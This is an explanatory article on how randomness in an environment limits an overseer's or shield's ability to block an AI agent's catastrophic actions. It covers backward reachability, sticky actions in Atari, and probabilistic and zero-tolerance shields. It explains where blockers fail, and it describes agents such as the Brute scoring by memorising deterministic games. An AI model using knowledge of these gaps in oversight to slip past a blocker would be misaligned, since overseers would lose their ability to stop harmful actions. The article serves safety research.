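# How randomness in an environment affects whether an agent's catastrophes can be prevented

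## What it means to block a catastrophe, and why randomness matters

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include software that plays a video game, the controller of a delivery drone, and a language model that edits files on someone's computer. The agent's environment is everything it acts on. After each action, the environment returns a new situation for the agent to act in. Most of an agent's mistakes waste a little time or money, but a few do irreversible harm, and an agent that learns from its mistakes can't learn from these until the harm is done. People who build agents therefore often add an overseer, a person or system that watches the agent and can stop an action before it takes effect.

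An overseer can block a catastrophe only if it can predict it, which depends partly on how random the environment is. In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of environments for training and testing language-model agents, gives mazes and block-moving puzzles as examples, because strict rules fix the outcome of every allowed move. In a stochastic environment, the same action can have different results, each with some probability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview article, uses the example of a drone that delivers packages between buildings. In one of its experiments, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off its chosen course, so a move that is usually harmless can sometimes make it hit a wall.

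Researchers usually describe both sorts of environment with one model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, which are the situations that can arise, and a set of actions. A reward R(s, a) scores the choice of action a in state s. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that this choice leads to state s′, and it depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a poor policy and improves it by trying actions and favouring those that bring more reward.

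A deterministic environment is an MDP in which P(s′ | s, a) equals 1 for one next state and 0 for all others. The next state is then a function of the state and action, s′ = T(s, a). Any result that holds for every MDP also holds for deterministic environments, but a guarantee proved only for deterministic environments may fail when transitions are random.

### The overseer's place in the loop

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even in the first minutes of training. They give no formal definition beyond this and leave the overseer to decide which actions qualify. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly and annoy other drivers, but it must never hit a pedestrian, however well it drives on average.

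People are slow and get tired, so the overseer is often automatic. A blocker is an automatic overseer that checks each proposed action and replaces those it classifies as too dangerous. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the blocker examines the pair (s, a) before any action reaches the environment. If the action is acceptable, the blocker passes it on unchanged; otherwise it sends a safe action a* instead. The environment responds to the action it receives by moving to a new state and returning a reward. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the agent receives a penalty in place of the normal reward whenever the blocker steps in, which discourages it from proposing such actions. The blocker still stays in place permanently, because the agent may keep exploring or forget what it has learned.

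A shield is a blocker that its designers compute from a model of the environment, usually with a stated guarantee. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place it either after the agent, where it corrects bad choices, or before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from. They require it to enforce the safety rule and to interfere as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could prevent a drone from crashing by never letting it take off.

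Blockers are already in everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check reviews the actions of Claude Code, a programming agent. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, in which case the agent looks for another approach.

### A corridor that ends in a drop

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of ten cells, with a drop beyond cell 10. It has two actions. "Run" moves it one cell forward and earns a point. "Stop" keeps it where it is and earns nothing. Falling is the catastrophe, but the agent chooses actions only to earn points, so it proposes "run" at every step. The blocker can replace "run" with "stop".

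Without randomness, preventing the catastrophe is easy. The blocker allows "run" in cells 1 to 9 and replaces it with "stop" in cell 10. The agent collects nine points, the most it can safely get, and then stays at the edge. Halting the agent in cell 7 would lose three points without making it any safer, because "stop" works just as reliably in cell 10.

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a correction at the last moment is enough to prevent it. They used only such catastrophes in their experiments on Atari video games, so that the human overseer needed no skill at the game. Many other harms cannot be prevented so late. In Pong, a player who is about to lose a point often cannot save it, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier.

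If the blocker has the rules of the corridor, it can find the action to refuse by simulating each action once and checking whether the agent lands in the drop. Simulating one step is enough here, but not in every deterministic environment. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a moving agent slides one more cell before "stop" takes effect. The state now has to record both the cell and whether the agent is moving. If a moving agent in cell 9 proposes "run", the blocker approves because the simulation puts the agent in cell 10, which is still solid floor, but from there both actions lead over the edge.

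Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this failure with a three-state example. Their system switches between an untrusted controller and a trusted fallback. The untrusted controller moves the system from the starting state to a middle state, which is harmless in itself, but from there both controllers lead to a crash. A check that looks only at the next state allows the move to the middle state. Simulating further ahead does not solve the problem in general, because the path from the middle state to the crash can always be made longer than the simulation covers.

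The middle state is irrecoverable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a safety violation but every sequence of actions from it ends in one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit the pedestrian in front of it but will, even if it brakes at once. A blocker that waits for visible danger will let the agent into such states, so a blocker needs to know in advance where they are.

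### Working backwards from the drop

A blocker can work out which actions to refuse by starting from the catastrophe and working backward. It first marks every catastrophic state. Then it marks any state where every action leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The blocker refuses any action that leads to a marked state.

On the slippery floor, the procedure starts with the drop and then marks "cell 10, moving", because both actions there lead over the edge. It then checks "cell 9, moving", where "run" leads to a marked state but "stop" slides the agent to "cell 10, standing", where it can stay forever. So "cell 9, moving" stays unmarked and the procedure ends. The blocker therefore blocks "run" in cell 9, one cell earlier than on the dry floor, and the agent slides to a halt at the edge.

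Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, write the procedure as an update rule. Let V(s) be 1 if s carries a mark and 0 if it does not. Begin with V(s) = 1 for the catastrophic states only, and apply

V(s) ← minₐ maxₛ′ V(s′)

to the other states until the values settle. The maximum runs over every next state that action a could produce, so it stands for the worst possible luck. The minimum runs over the actions, and stands for the freedom to pick the best of them. In a deterministic environment each action has one result, luck drops out, and the rule shrinks to V(s) ← minₐ V(T(s, a)). Schmalz and Jain prove that a careful version of the procedure takes time proportional, at worst, to the number of transitions. With one result per action, that is the number of state-action pairs. The slippery corridor has forty.

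The guarantee follows by induction. Every unmarked state has at least one action that leads to another unmarked state, since otherwise the procedure would have marked it. If a run starts in an unmarked state, the blocker can therefore always send an action that keeps the agent in unmarked states, however long the run lasts. The guarantee doesn't cover runs that start in a marked state. For example, the blocker can't prevent a catastrophe if the agent starts out already sliding in cell 10.

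What a blocker allows also depends on which later actions it assumes are available. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for a set of states that the trusted fallback can never leave, but they also show that relying on the fallback alone can rule out safe manoeuvres. In their example, the fallback would crash from a certain state, while the untrusted controller would steer safely back out of it. A rule that relies only on the fallback never lets the system enter that state, so it forbids the safe manoeuvre too. The backward procedure avoids this by considering all the actions. In a deterministic environment, it blocks an action only when catastrophe is certain to follow.

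Thomas and colleagues presumably mean something like this when they remark in a footnote that "Determinism makes safety essentially trivial in tabular MDPs." A tabular MDP is one with few enough states and actions to list in a table. They do not argue for the claim, and it hardly needs an argument if the environment is known and can be listed. Most environments that people care about are either unknown or too large to list.

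### When nobody knows where the drop is

Suppose the blocker has no map of the corridor and doesn't know that it ends. If the environment is deterministic, a single fall would show the blocker what "run" always does in cell 10, but the overseer will not accept even one fall. Saunders and colleagues argue against relying on reinforcement learning alone for this reason. An agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the result.

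Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the situation "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by acting, because any untried action might lead to paradise or disaster and the agent has no way to tell which. This problem comes from the agent's ignorance and would be just as bad in an environment without randomness.

The agent needs another source of knowledge, so Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor. They score each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet, and multiply the scores together. The product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, so a single score of zero makes it zero. They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Even with this assumption, they prove that in general an algorithm either keeps asking the mentor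 constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They get a better result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. Their algorithm then gets closer and closer to the mentor's safety record while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach with an agent that acts alone in states close to those it has asked about and asks for help in the others.

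A model of the environment can do the same job, even if it is incomplete. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. The designer knows only that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, that between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and that each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Those bounds are enough to compute a shield that blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow with no outflow could otherwise overfill it. The guarantee depends on the bounds being correct. If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

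### When the world is too large to list

The backward procedure also needs memory to store all those marks. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Schmalz and Jain tested problems with up to 80 integer variables bounded by 70. If each variable can take about 70 values, there are more than 10^147 possible combinations. Their backward procedure ran out of memory while it was still listing the catastrophic states, before it had taken its first backward step. With a compressed representation of the states, it completed a few steps before it ran out of memory again.

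Some safety questions about a large world can still be answered. Schmalz and Jain had more success when they asked about one state at a time. Their alternative algorithm starts with a guess at a safe policy and repairs it wherever it turns out to be unsafe. It settled almost all of the same problems within a second, because it usually had to explore only a small part of the world. But a complete map is out of reach when the world is too large. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that current shielding methods can handle up to billions of states, after designers have removed features irrelevant to safety, and warns that real applications may need far more.

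When positions and speeds vary continuously, there is no such list. Thomas and colleagues study this case, so their method is still needed despite their footnote. Their agents control simulated robots that must not fall over, and they plan with a model learned from experience. The method caused a fraction of the violations of the rival methods they tested, a real improvement but still some way from zero. They kept to deterministic dynamics and left experiments with randomness for later.

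A blocker can fail even without randomness if it knows too little about the environment or the environment is too large. The dry corridor lets us isolate the effect of randomness, because it has only ten cells and the blocker has a perfect map. Suppose the environment now occasionally ignores "stop" and repeats the previous "run", as in a common test rule for Atari games. If the blocker also knows how likely this is, can it still guarantee that the agent will never fall, and can it still wait until cell 10 to intervene?

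## Where the randomness comes from

Chance can enter the corridor in at least six ways, including a "stop" command that sometimes fails. Each rules out a different prediction that the blocker could otherwise make.

Randomness interferes least with preventing catastrophes when it only sets the starting state. If every run begins in a random cell, nobody can say beforehand how long the agent will take to reach the edge. But once the blocker sees the starting cell, it can predict the effect of every command, so the rule for the dry corridor still works.

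Unreliable execution is more serious, because the blocker knows which action it sent but not which action the environment will carry out. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, treat this as a faulty channel between the agent and the environment. If C(ã | a) is the probability that the environment executes ã after receiving a, then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ C(ã | a) P₀(s′ | s, ã),

where the sum runs over all actions ã and P₀ gives the transition probabilities for actions as executed. Suppose "stop" turns into "run" a quarter of the time. In cell 10, the blocker's safest command then leads to the drop with probability 1/4. The fault weakens the blocker's corrections as much as the agent's own actions.

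The environment can also change at random, whatever the agent does. For example, a gust of wind might push the agent forward while it is standing still. The blocker can then predict what the command will do, but not what else will happen in the same step.

A blocker with incomplete observations may know the rules perfectly but not know which state the environment is in. In thick fog, for example, the corridor is still deterministic, but the blocker can't tell cell 9 from cell 10, and "run" is harmless in one and fatal in the other.

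Other actors are harder to describe with fixed probabilities. A second agent in the corridor might push the first, perhaps more often near the edge. The blocker can estimate the chance of a push from past behaviour, but the estimate will be wrong if the second agent changes its habits in response to the blocker. A cautious blocker can instead plan for the worst possible move by using a maximum, as in Schmalz and Jain's update rule.

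Finally, the agent may make random choices of its own. Many learning agents occasionally try a random action to see what happens, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) classes as algorithmic uncertainty. Language-model agents also vary from run to run. A blocker doesn't need to predict these choices, because it checks each proposed action before it takes effect. But an overseer can't predict where the agent will be in twenty steps, because that depends on random choices the agent hasn't made yet.

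### How an agent could win without looking

Since 2013, many researchers have tested agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs Atari 2600 games in an emulator. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the original console had no source of randomness and that the platform started each game in the same state. The same sequence of joystick moves therefore always produced the same game.

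An agent could therefore do well without reacting to the screen. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) describes two trained networks that did this. The network for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, pressed "up" at every step. The one for Bowling played a fixed opening and then repeated a loop of actions, although this was hard to notice by watching it play.

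Some of the researchers behind the Atari platform had built an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit determinism. It stores a tree of every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered. In a deterministic game, trying an action once at a given point in the tree shows what that action will always do there. After each game, the Brute works backward from the last step and updates the best score found so far from each point. It then replays the best sequence, occasionally taking a random action to search for a better one.

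Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two ordinary learning methods: DQN, which trains a neural network on the screen images, and Sarsa(λ), which scores actions using simple hand-designed features of the screen. After 50 million frames of play, the Brute was well ahead in two of the five games, Asterix and Space Invaders, but behind in the other three, including Freeway, where it hardly scored. In an earlier comparison that used a different scoring procedure, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

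### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted to add randomness that would expose this kind of memorised play. They set themselves some requirements. The executed action should depend only on the agent's current choice and the last action executed. Agents that don't rely on determinism should score as well as before, and the change should not require any work on the emulator itself. Their solution, sticky actions, has one parameter, the stickiness ς. If the agent chooses action a at time t, the environment executes

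Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

With ς = 0.25, the environment repeats the last executed action a quarter of the time instead of executing the agent's new choice. This is an MDP only if the state includes the last executed action. An agent in cell 10 is in danger if that action was "run", because the environment may repeat it, whereas repeating "stop" would do no harm.

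The length of the delay follows from the rule. Suppose the agent has been running and the blocker now sends "stop" at every step. Each "stop" fails with probability 0.25, independently of the others. For the agent to run exactly k more times before it stops, k commands in a row must fail and the next must succeed, so the probability is

0.25ᵏ × 0.75.

The agent therefore stops at once 75% of the time, after one extra step about 19% of the time, and after two extra steps about 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a step. Machado and colleagues print this formula with the two probabilities swapped, as (1 − ς)ᵏς, which would make the agent stop at once only a quarter of the time. Longer delays quickly become less likely, but their probability never reaches zero. The delay therefore has no upper limit, which affects how early a blocker has to act.

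In real Atari tests, the rule applies to every frame, while agents usually choose a new action only every few frames. Machado and colleagues had their agents hold each action for five frames. At that setting, a new choice has no effect only if the rule overrides it on all five frames, which happens about once in a thousand times. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the platform's current documentation, 25% was chosen because it was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag in the controls.

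Even so, it was enough to ruin the Brute. The table shows average scores without stickiness and with 25% stickiness.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
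| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

A stored sequence works only if every change of action happens on time. If the sequence contains 20 changes, the chance that all of them are on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After the first late change, the game probably no longer matches any that the Brute has played, so its tree can't help it choose actions.

Sticky actions did affect the ordinary learners somewhat. Sarsa(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders. Across 60 games, Machado and colleagues report lower scores for the two learners only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. But Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, found that stickiness typically lowers scores, although the stronger of the two agents they compared stayed ahead. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), an agent's mean score also fell slightly. The researchers attribute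 this to a mismatch in its training data, which recorded the action the agent had chosen even when the game had executed a different one. An overseer who relies on a log of commands faces the same mismatch.

### Other ways to add randomness

The simplest alternative is to begin each game with a random number of "no-ops", actions that do nothing. This changes the starting state and leaves the rest of the game deterministic. Machado and colleagues point out that no-ops have no effect in Freeway and that methods like the Brute still do well with them. But a small set of starting states makes an overseer's job easier. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) started each game from 30 states and ran trained agents to the end from each one. Since the games and the agents were deterministic from there on, 30 runs covered everything that could happen.

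Uniform action noise has a small probability of replacing the agent's choice with an action drawn at random from all the legal ones. This can be much more dangerous than stickiness. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. With sticky actions, an agent can switch to a no-op before it lands near the edge, and the old action will probably have stopped repeating in time. With uniform noise, the agent can jump off at any moment while it is near the edge. In the corridor, stickiness can't move an agent that has already stopped in cell 10, but uniform noise will eventually push it over.

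Random frame skips make each action last for a random number of frames. Giacobbe and Kroening note that, unlike with sticky actions, this number has a maximum. A blocker can therefore plan for the longest case and be certain that nothing worse will happen. However, the agent can't react to anything until the current action ends. Machado and colleagues also object that every new action takes effect immediately, which gives the agent perfect reaction time.

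Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions as the standard, but nine years later researchers still use games both with and without them. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the platform now registers two versions of each game by default, one with 25% stickiness, following their recommendations, and one with none. The version without stickiness is the most popular, according to the same documentation.

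Recent studies are just as divided. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) reports training and testing on 57 games with 25% stickiness. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests models that take in both images and text, with stickiness switched off to remove randomness. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes all the tasks in Atari 100k, a popular benchmark of 26 games, as deterministic, and uses random frame skips in a separate test on three games. For most of the games in one part of *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the researchers used random no-ops so that the agent would not repeat the same run. In *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025), the agents trained without randomness and then faced 25% stickiness in a final test for memorisation. Readers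 can therefore learn little from an Atari score about how an agent copes with chance unless the researchers also report these settings.

### Random to whom?

Whether an environment is deterministic or random depends partly on what the observer can see. Giacobbe and Kroening explain that some Atari games have chance events, which the game computes from a starting number, or seed. Some games take the seed from the timing of the human player's first moves. Anyone who has the seed and the program can predict the whole game, but a person watching the screen sees events that look random.

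If z is the hidden number, the game computes the next state as s′ = T(s, a, z), which involves no chance. An observer who can't see z assigns a probability b(z) to each possible value. For this observer, the probability of reaching s′ is the sum of b(z) over all values of z for which T(s, a, z) = s′. These probabilities come entirely from the observer's ignorance of z. *Synchronizing to the Environment* makes the more general point that a regularity an observer fails to notice turns into apparent randomness.

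*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the usual names for the two cases. Aleatoric uncertainty is the natural variability of a process, and epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. The two often occur together. A blocker may know that "stop" sometimes fails but not how often. It can learn the failure rate by watching many attempts, but it still won't know whether the next "stop" will work.

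Which name applies can depend on what the observer has access to. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* treats the shape of the next piece in Tetris as aleatoric, because even a player who knows the game perfectly can't predict it. But if the program computes the shapes from a seed, someone who can read its memory can work out the next piece. The same is presumably true of sticky actions, since software has to generate the repeats. An overseer with a full copy of the program, including the seed, could run it forward and see exactly which commands will fail. Better access can therefore sometimes remove all the randomness from a software environment, but it can't do that for a drone flying in wind.

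### Separating chance from missing information

Barsainyan and colleagues give a formula that separates the two. Suppose an observer sees o, which is compatible with several true states s, and gives each of them a probability b(s | o). The variance of the next state, a measure of how widely the possible results spread, is then

Var[s′ | o, a] = E[Var(s′ | s, a)] + Var(E[s′ | s, a]),

where the outer average and the outer variance on the right are both taken over the possible true states. The first term is the spread that would remain if the observer knew the true state. The second comes from not knowing it.

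For example, suppose an agent is running through fog and is equally likely to be in cell 8 or cell 10. The drop counts as cell 11. The blocker sends "stop", which fails a quarter of the time and lets the agent run one more cell. Whichever cell the agent is in, the chance that "stop" fails contributes a variance of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The agent's average next position is 8.25 from cell 8 and 10.25 from cell 10, and the variance of those two averages is 1. A sensor that could locate the agent through the fog would therefore remove 1 of the total variance of 1.1875.

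The sensor does not remove the danger to the same degree. In the fog, the agent falls with probability 1/8, because it falls only if it is in cell 10 and "stop" fails. When the fog clears, the blocker learns that the probability is either 1/4, if the agent is in cell 10, or 0 otherwise. It knows much more about where the agent is, but "stop" is no more reliable than before. Variance measures how far apart the results are, regardless of which are catastrophic.

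Barsainyan and colleagues modified four Atari games to test how agents cope with each source of randomness, then trained two agents on them, DreamerV3 and STORM. Both agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next, and use it to practise. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks, replacing 30% of actions with random ones cut DreamerV3's average score from 61 to 9 and STORM's from 24 to 9. These results don't contradict the milder effects that Machado and colleagues found, because the paper gives sticky actions as an example of this type of randomness but uses uniform action noise in its formula and experiments.

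In another version of Breakout, a quarter of the ball's hits on blocks did not count. DreamerV3 fell to about 23% of its normal score, and STORM to 68% of its own. The paper's text gives a fall to 15%, which doesn't match its table. Each setting had only three training runs, and DreamerV3's normal score varied enormously between them, so the exact size of its drop is uncertain.

Missing information lowered the agents' scores only when they needed it. In Boxing, both agents normally scored about 85. Hiding the score and the clock made almost no difference, but hiding the opponent 70% of the time lowered their scores to between 50 and 60.

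An experiment on BankHeist, a game about robbing banks in a series of cities, matters more for an overseer. In the modified version, the player's car jumps to a different city with probability 0.001 at each step. Barsainyan and colleagues repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in the normal and modified games, and compared the actual variance with the variance the world models predicted. The jumps raised the actual variance by about 300 in both tests, but raised the predicted variance by only 0.005 for DreamerV3 and 0.012 for STORM. In their conclusion, they describe this as an underestimate by a factor of 300, but 300 is the difference between two variances, not their ratio.

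The figure is only a rough guide, because one jump changes every later screen and may inflate the measured variance. Still, the models almost completely failed to capture a rare event that should have occurred about 100 times in 100,000 steps of training. Catastrophes are often rare too, and a blocker that relied on such a model would fail to predict them.

An agent can have this weakness and still score well. When Barsainyan and colleagues hid parts of the cities in BankHeist, DreamerV3 scored higher on average than in the normal game. It had learned to stay near the city gates and rob the banks close to them, so it avoided most of the hidden parts.

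### Chaos

A chaotic system is deterministic, but tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. *Learning to track environment state via predictive autoencoding* (2021) notes that people often have to model such systems as random anyway.

Suppose a machine controls a trapdoor in the corridor. It holds a number x between 0 and 1. At each step it doubles x and, if the result is 1 or more, subtracts 1. The trapdoor opens whenever x is at least 0.75. If x starts at 0.300, the next eight values are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so the trapdoor opens at steps 4 and 8. If x starts at 0.301, the values are 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264, 0.528 and 0.056, so the trapdoor opens at step 4 but not at step 8.

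The rule is deterministic, so a blocker that knew x exactly could predict the trapdoor forever. But any error in measuring x doubles at each step. An error of 0.001 grows about a thousandfold in ten steps, and by then the measurement is useless for locating x. Measuring x a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps. Beyond that, the blocker can only estimate the probability that the trapdoor is open. For almost all starting values, x is at least 0.75 a quarter of the time in the long run, so the blocker may as well put that probability at 25%.

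In the formula of Barsainyan and colleagues, all of this uncertainty belongs to the second term, missing information, although no realistic sensor could remove it for long. It is still quite different from a "stop" that fails at random, because chaos mostly spoils long-range forecasts. An error of 0.001 grows only to 0.002 after one step, so a blocker that can wait until the last moment will rarely be wrong about the trapdoor. If it needed 30 steps' notice, it would have to measure x to about one part in a billion.

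## Harms that can be avoided for certain and harms that can only be made unlikely

In a deterministic environment, a blocker only has to keep the agent out of irrecoverable states, because the agent can avoid catastrophe forever from any other harmless state. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls states from which this is possible "viable".

With sticky actions, some states aren't irrecoverable, but no policy can guarantee that the agent survives from them. For example, if the agent has just run into cell 10 of the corridor, "stop" saves it only three times out of four.

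### The lowest achievable risk

Researchers therefore replace the yes-or-no question with a number, the lowest probability of catastrophe that any policy can achieve from a given state. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define this minimum for environments with finitely many states, where a single policy can always achieve it from every state at once. If V(s) is the minimum for state s, then V(s) = 1 for catastrophic states, and for all others

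V(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is Schmalz and Jain's update rule with an average over the next states in place of the maximum. A bad outcome now counts in proportion to its probability.

Three states of the sticky corridor are easy to solve by hand. If the last executed action was "stop", the agent can stand still forever by continuing to choose "stop", so its risk is 0. In the states below, the last executed action was "run". From cell 10, choosing "run" again always leads to the drop, while choosing "stop" leads there a quarter of the time. We can then use the result for cell 10 to work out the result for cell 9, and so on.

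| State | Risk if the agent chooses "run" | Risk if it chooses "stop" | V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 10, running | 1 | 1/4 × 1 | 1/4 |
| Cell 9, running | 1/4 | 1/4 × 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Cell 8, running | 1/16 | 1/4 × 1/16 | 1/64 |

Each extra cell of distance divides the risk by four, so for an agent running in cell c it is (1/4)¹¹⁻ᶜ.

This shortcut works because the agent never moves backward. In an environment with loops, we can set V to 0 everywhere except in the catastrophic states and apply the rule repeatedly. After k rounds, V(s) is the lowest achievable risk of a catastrophe within k steps, and it rises towards the true value as k grows. Starting from 0 matters because many numbers can satisfy the equation for a state, and the right answer is the smallest. For example, when a standing agent chooses "stop", it returns to the same state, so the equation for that state partly reduces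 to V(s) = V(s).

### Choosing how much risk counts as irrecoverable

Thomas and colleagues use this minimum to extend their definition to random environments. They call a state p-irrecoverable if its lowest achievable risk is at least p, and p-safe otherwise. In a deterministic environment, the lowest achievable risk is always 0 or 1, so the same states are p-irrecoverable for every p above 0. In the sticky corridor, the choice of p matters. With p = 0.1, only "cell 10, running" is p-irrecoverable. With p = 0.01, cells 8 and 9 are too. The name is a little misleading, since an agent in "cell 10, running" can still have a 75% chance of survival.

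Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, define the same kind of boundary, and their blocker overrides actions that would take the agent across it. Their earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), uses a related criterion, which is whether one backup controller can return the system to a known safe region within N steps with high enough probability. One controller is easier to check than the best of all policies, but this criterion can reject states from which a better controller would have recovered.

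Thomas and colleagues also tried to extend their main guarantee to random environments. In the deterministic case, they penalise the agent at every step after a violation and prove that a large enough penalty makes it prefer every safe action to every unsafe one. The proof assumes that harm follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. For random environments, they assume instead that a p-irrecoverable action leads to harm within H steps with probability at least q, and they note that q cannot exceed p. Their formula for the penalty then divides by qγᴴ − p, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that scales down rewards for each step of delay. This quantity is negative because q is at most p and γ is below 1. Dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the condition sets a maximum penalty when the argument needs a minimum.

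The difficulty can lead the agent to choose the more dangerous action. Suppose p is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. One action causes a catastrophe immediately with probability 9%, and another causes one 50 steps later with probability 10%. Only the first is p-safe. But discounting shrinks the later harm by about 40%, so the agent treats its probability as about 6% and prefers the second action. A larger penalty only strengthens that preference. Thomas and colleagues offer the extension only as a possibility, without experiments.

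### Zero tolerance is the same as a worst-case opponent

Some overseers won't accept any risk. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, give a short argument for what a policy must do to meet that standard.

Suppose a policy has at least one possible run that ends in a catastrophe, at step n. The probability of the first n steps of that run is the product of their transition probabilities and, if the agent chooses at random, the probabilities of its choices. Each of these is positive, since otherwise the run would be impossible. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so the policy has a positive probability of causing a catastrophe. A policy is therefore safe with probability one only if none of its possible runs ends in a catastrophe.

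Zero tolerance is the same requirement as safety against an opponent who picks the result of every action and may pick any result with a probability above zero. If the opponent can force a catastrophe, the run that leads to it is possible, so by the argument above the policy isn't safe with probability one. If the opponent can't, no possible run contains a catastrophe.

Only the list of possible outcomes matters, not how probable each one is. A blocker with zero tolerance can use the backward procedure with its maximum, exactly as Schmalz and Jain wrote it, without knowing whether "stop" fails a quarter of the time or once in a trillion. Chatterjee and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. The agent has to guard against every outcome that is possible in any environment its observations haven't ruled out.

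*Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) cites the known result that if policies in a finite MDP can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, then some policy brings it to exactly zero. If no policy does, an overseer cannot reduce the risk below a fixed positive minimum, such as the 1/4 for an agent running in cell 10.

Reaching a goal is different, because a run fails only if it goes on forever without reaching the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a deck that has one card missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like before naming the missing card. A player who waits until 51 different cards have turned up will win with probability one. But an opponent who controlled the shuffle could show the same card forever, so the player would never learn which card is missing.

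The proof also needs each outcome to have a positive probability. If the wind speed can take any value in a range, each exact value has probability zero. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) handles this case by assuming that the disturbance stays within a known bounded set, that it has a positive probability of falling near any given point of the set, and that a small change in it has a small effect. If one sequence of gusts carries the system out of the safe region, all sequences close enough to it do too, and together they have a positive probability.

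### Randomness with and without a limit

How much an agent must give up under zero tolerance depends on whether the randomness has a limit. Suppose "stop" can fail at most five times in a row. If the blocker sends "stop" when the agent reaches cell 5, the agent will come to rest in cell 10 at worst, so the blocker can guarantee that it never falls. But if "stop" works the first time, the agent has to stay in cell 5 with four points, since another "run" could end in the drop. On the dry floor it could have had nine points. The blocker would have to step in at the same cell even if the chance of five failures in a row were one in a trillion.

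Real sticky actions have no such limit. The first "run" from a standstill in cell 1 takes the agent to cell 2. Even if the blocker then sends "stop" at every step, there is a (1/4)⁹ chance, or 1 in 262,144, that nine stops in a row fail and the agent goes over the edge. A blocker with zero tolerance has to refuse that first "run", so the agent never earns a point. Making the corridor a thousand cells long would not help, because the risk would still be above zero. Heck and colleagues likewise criticize classical shields, which may block most of what an agent wants to do because they forbid any action with even a tiny chance of later harm. Newer shields accept some risk for this reason.

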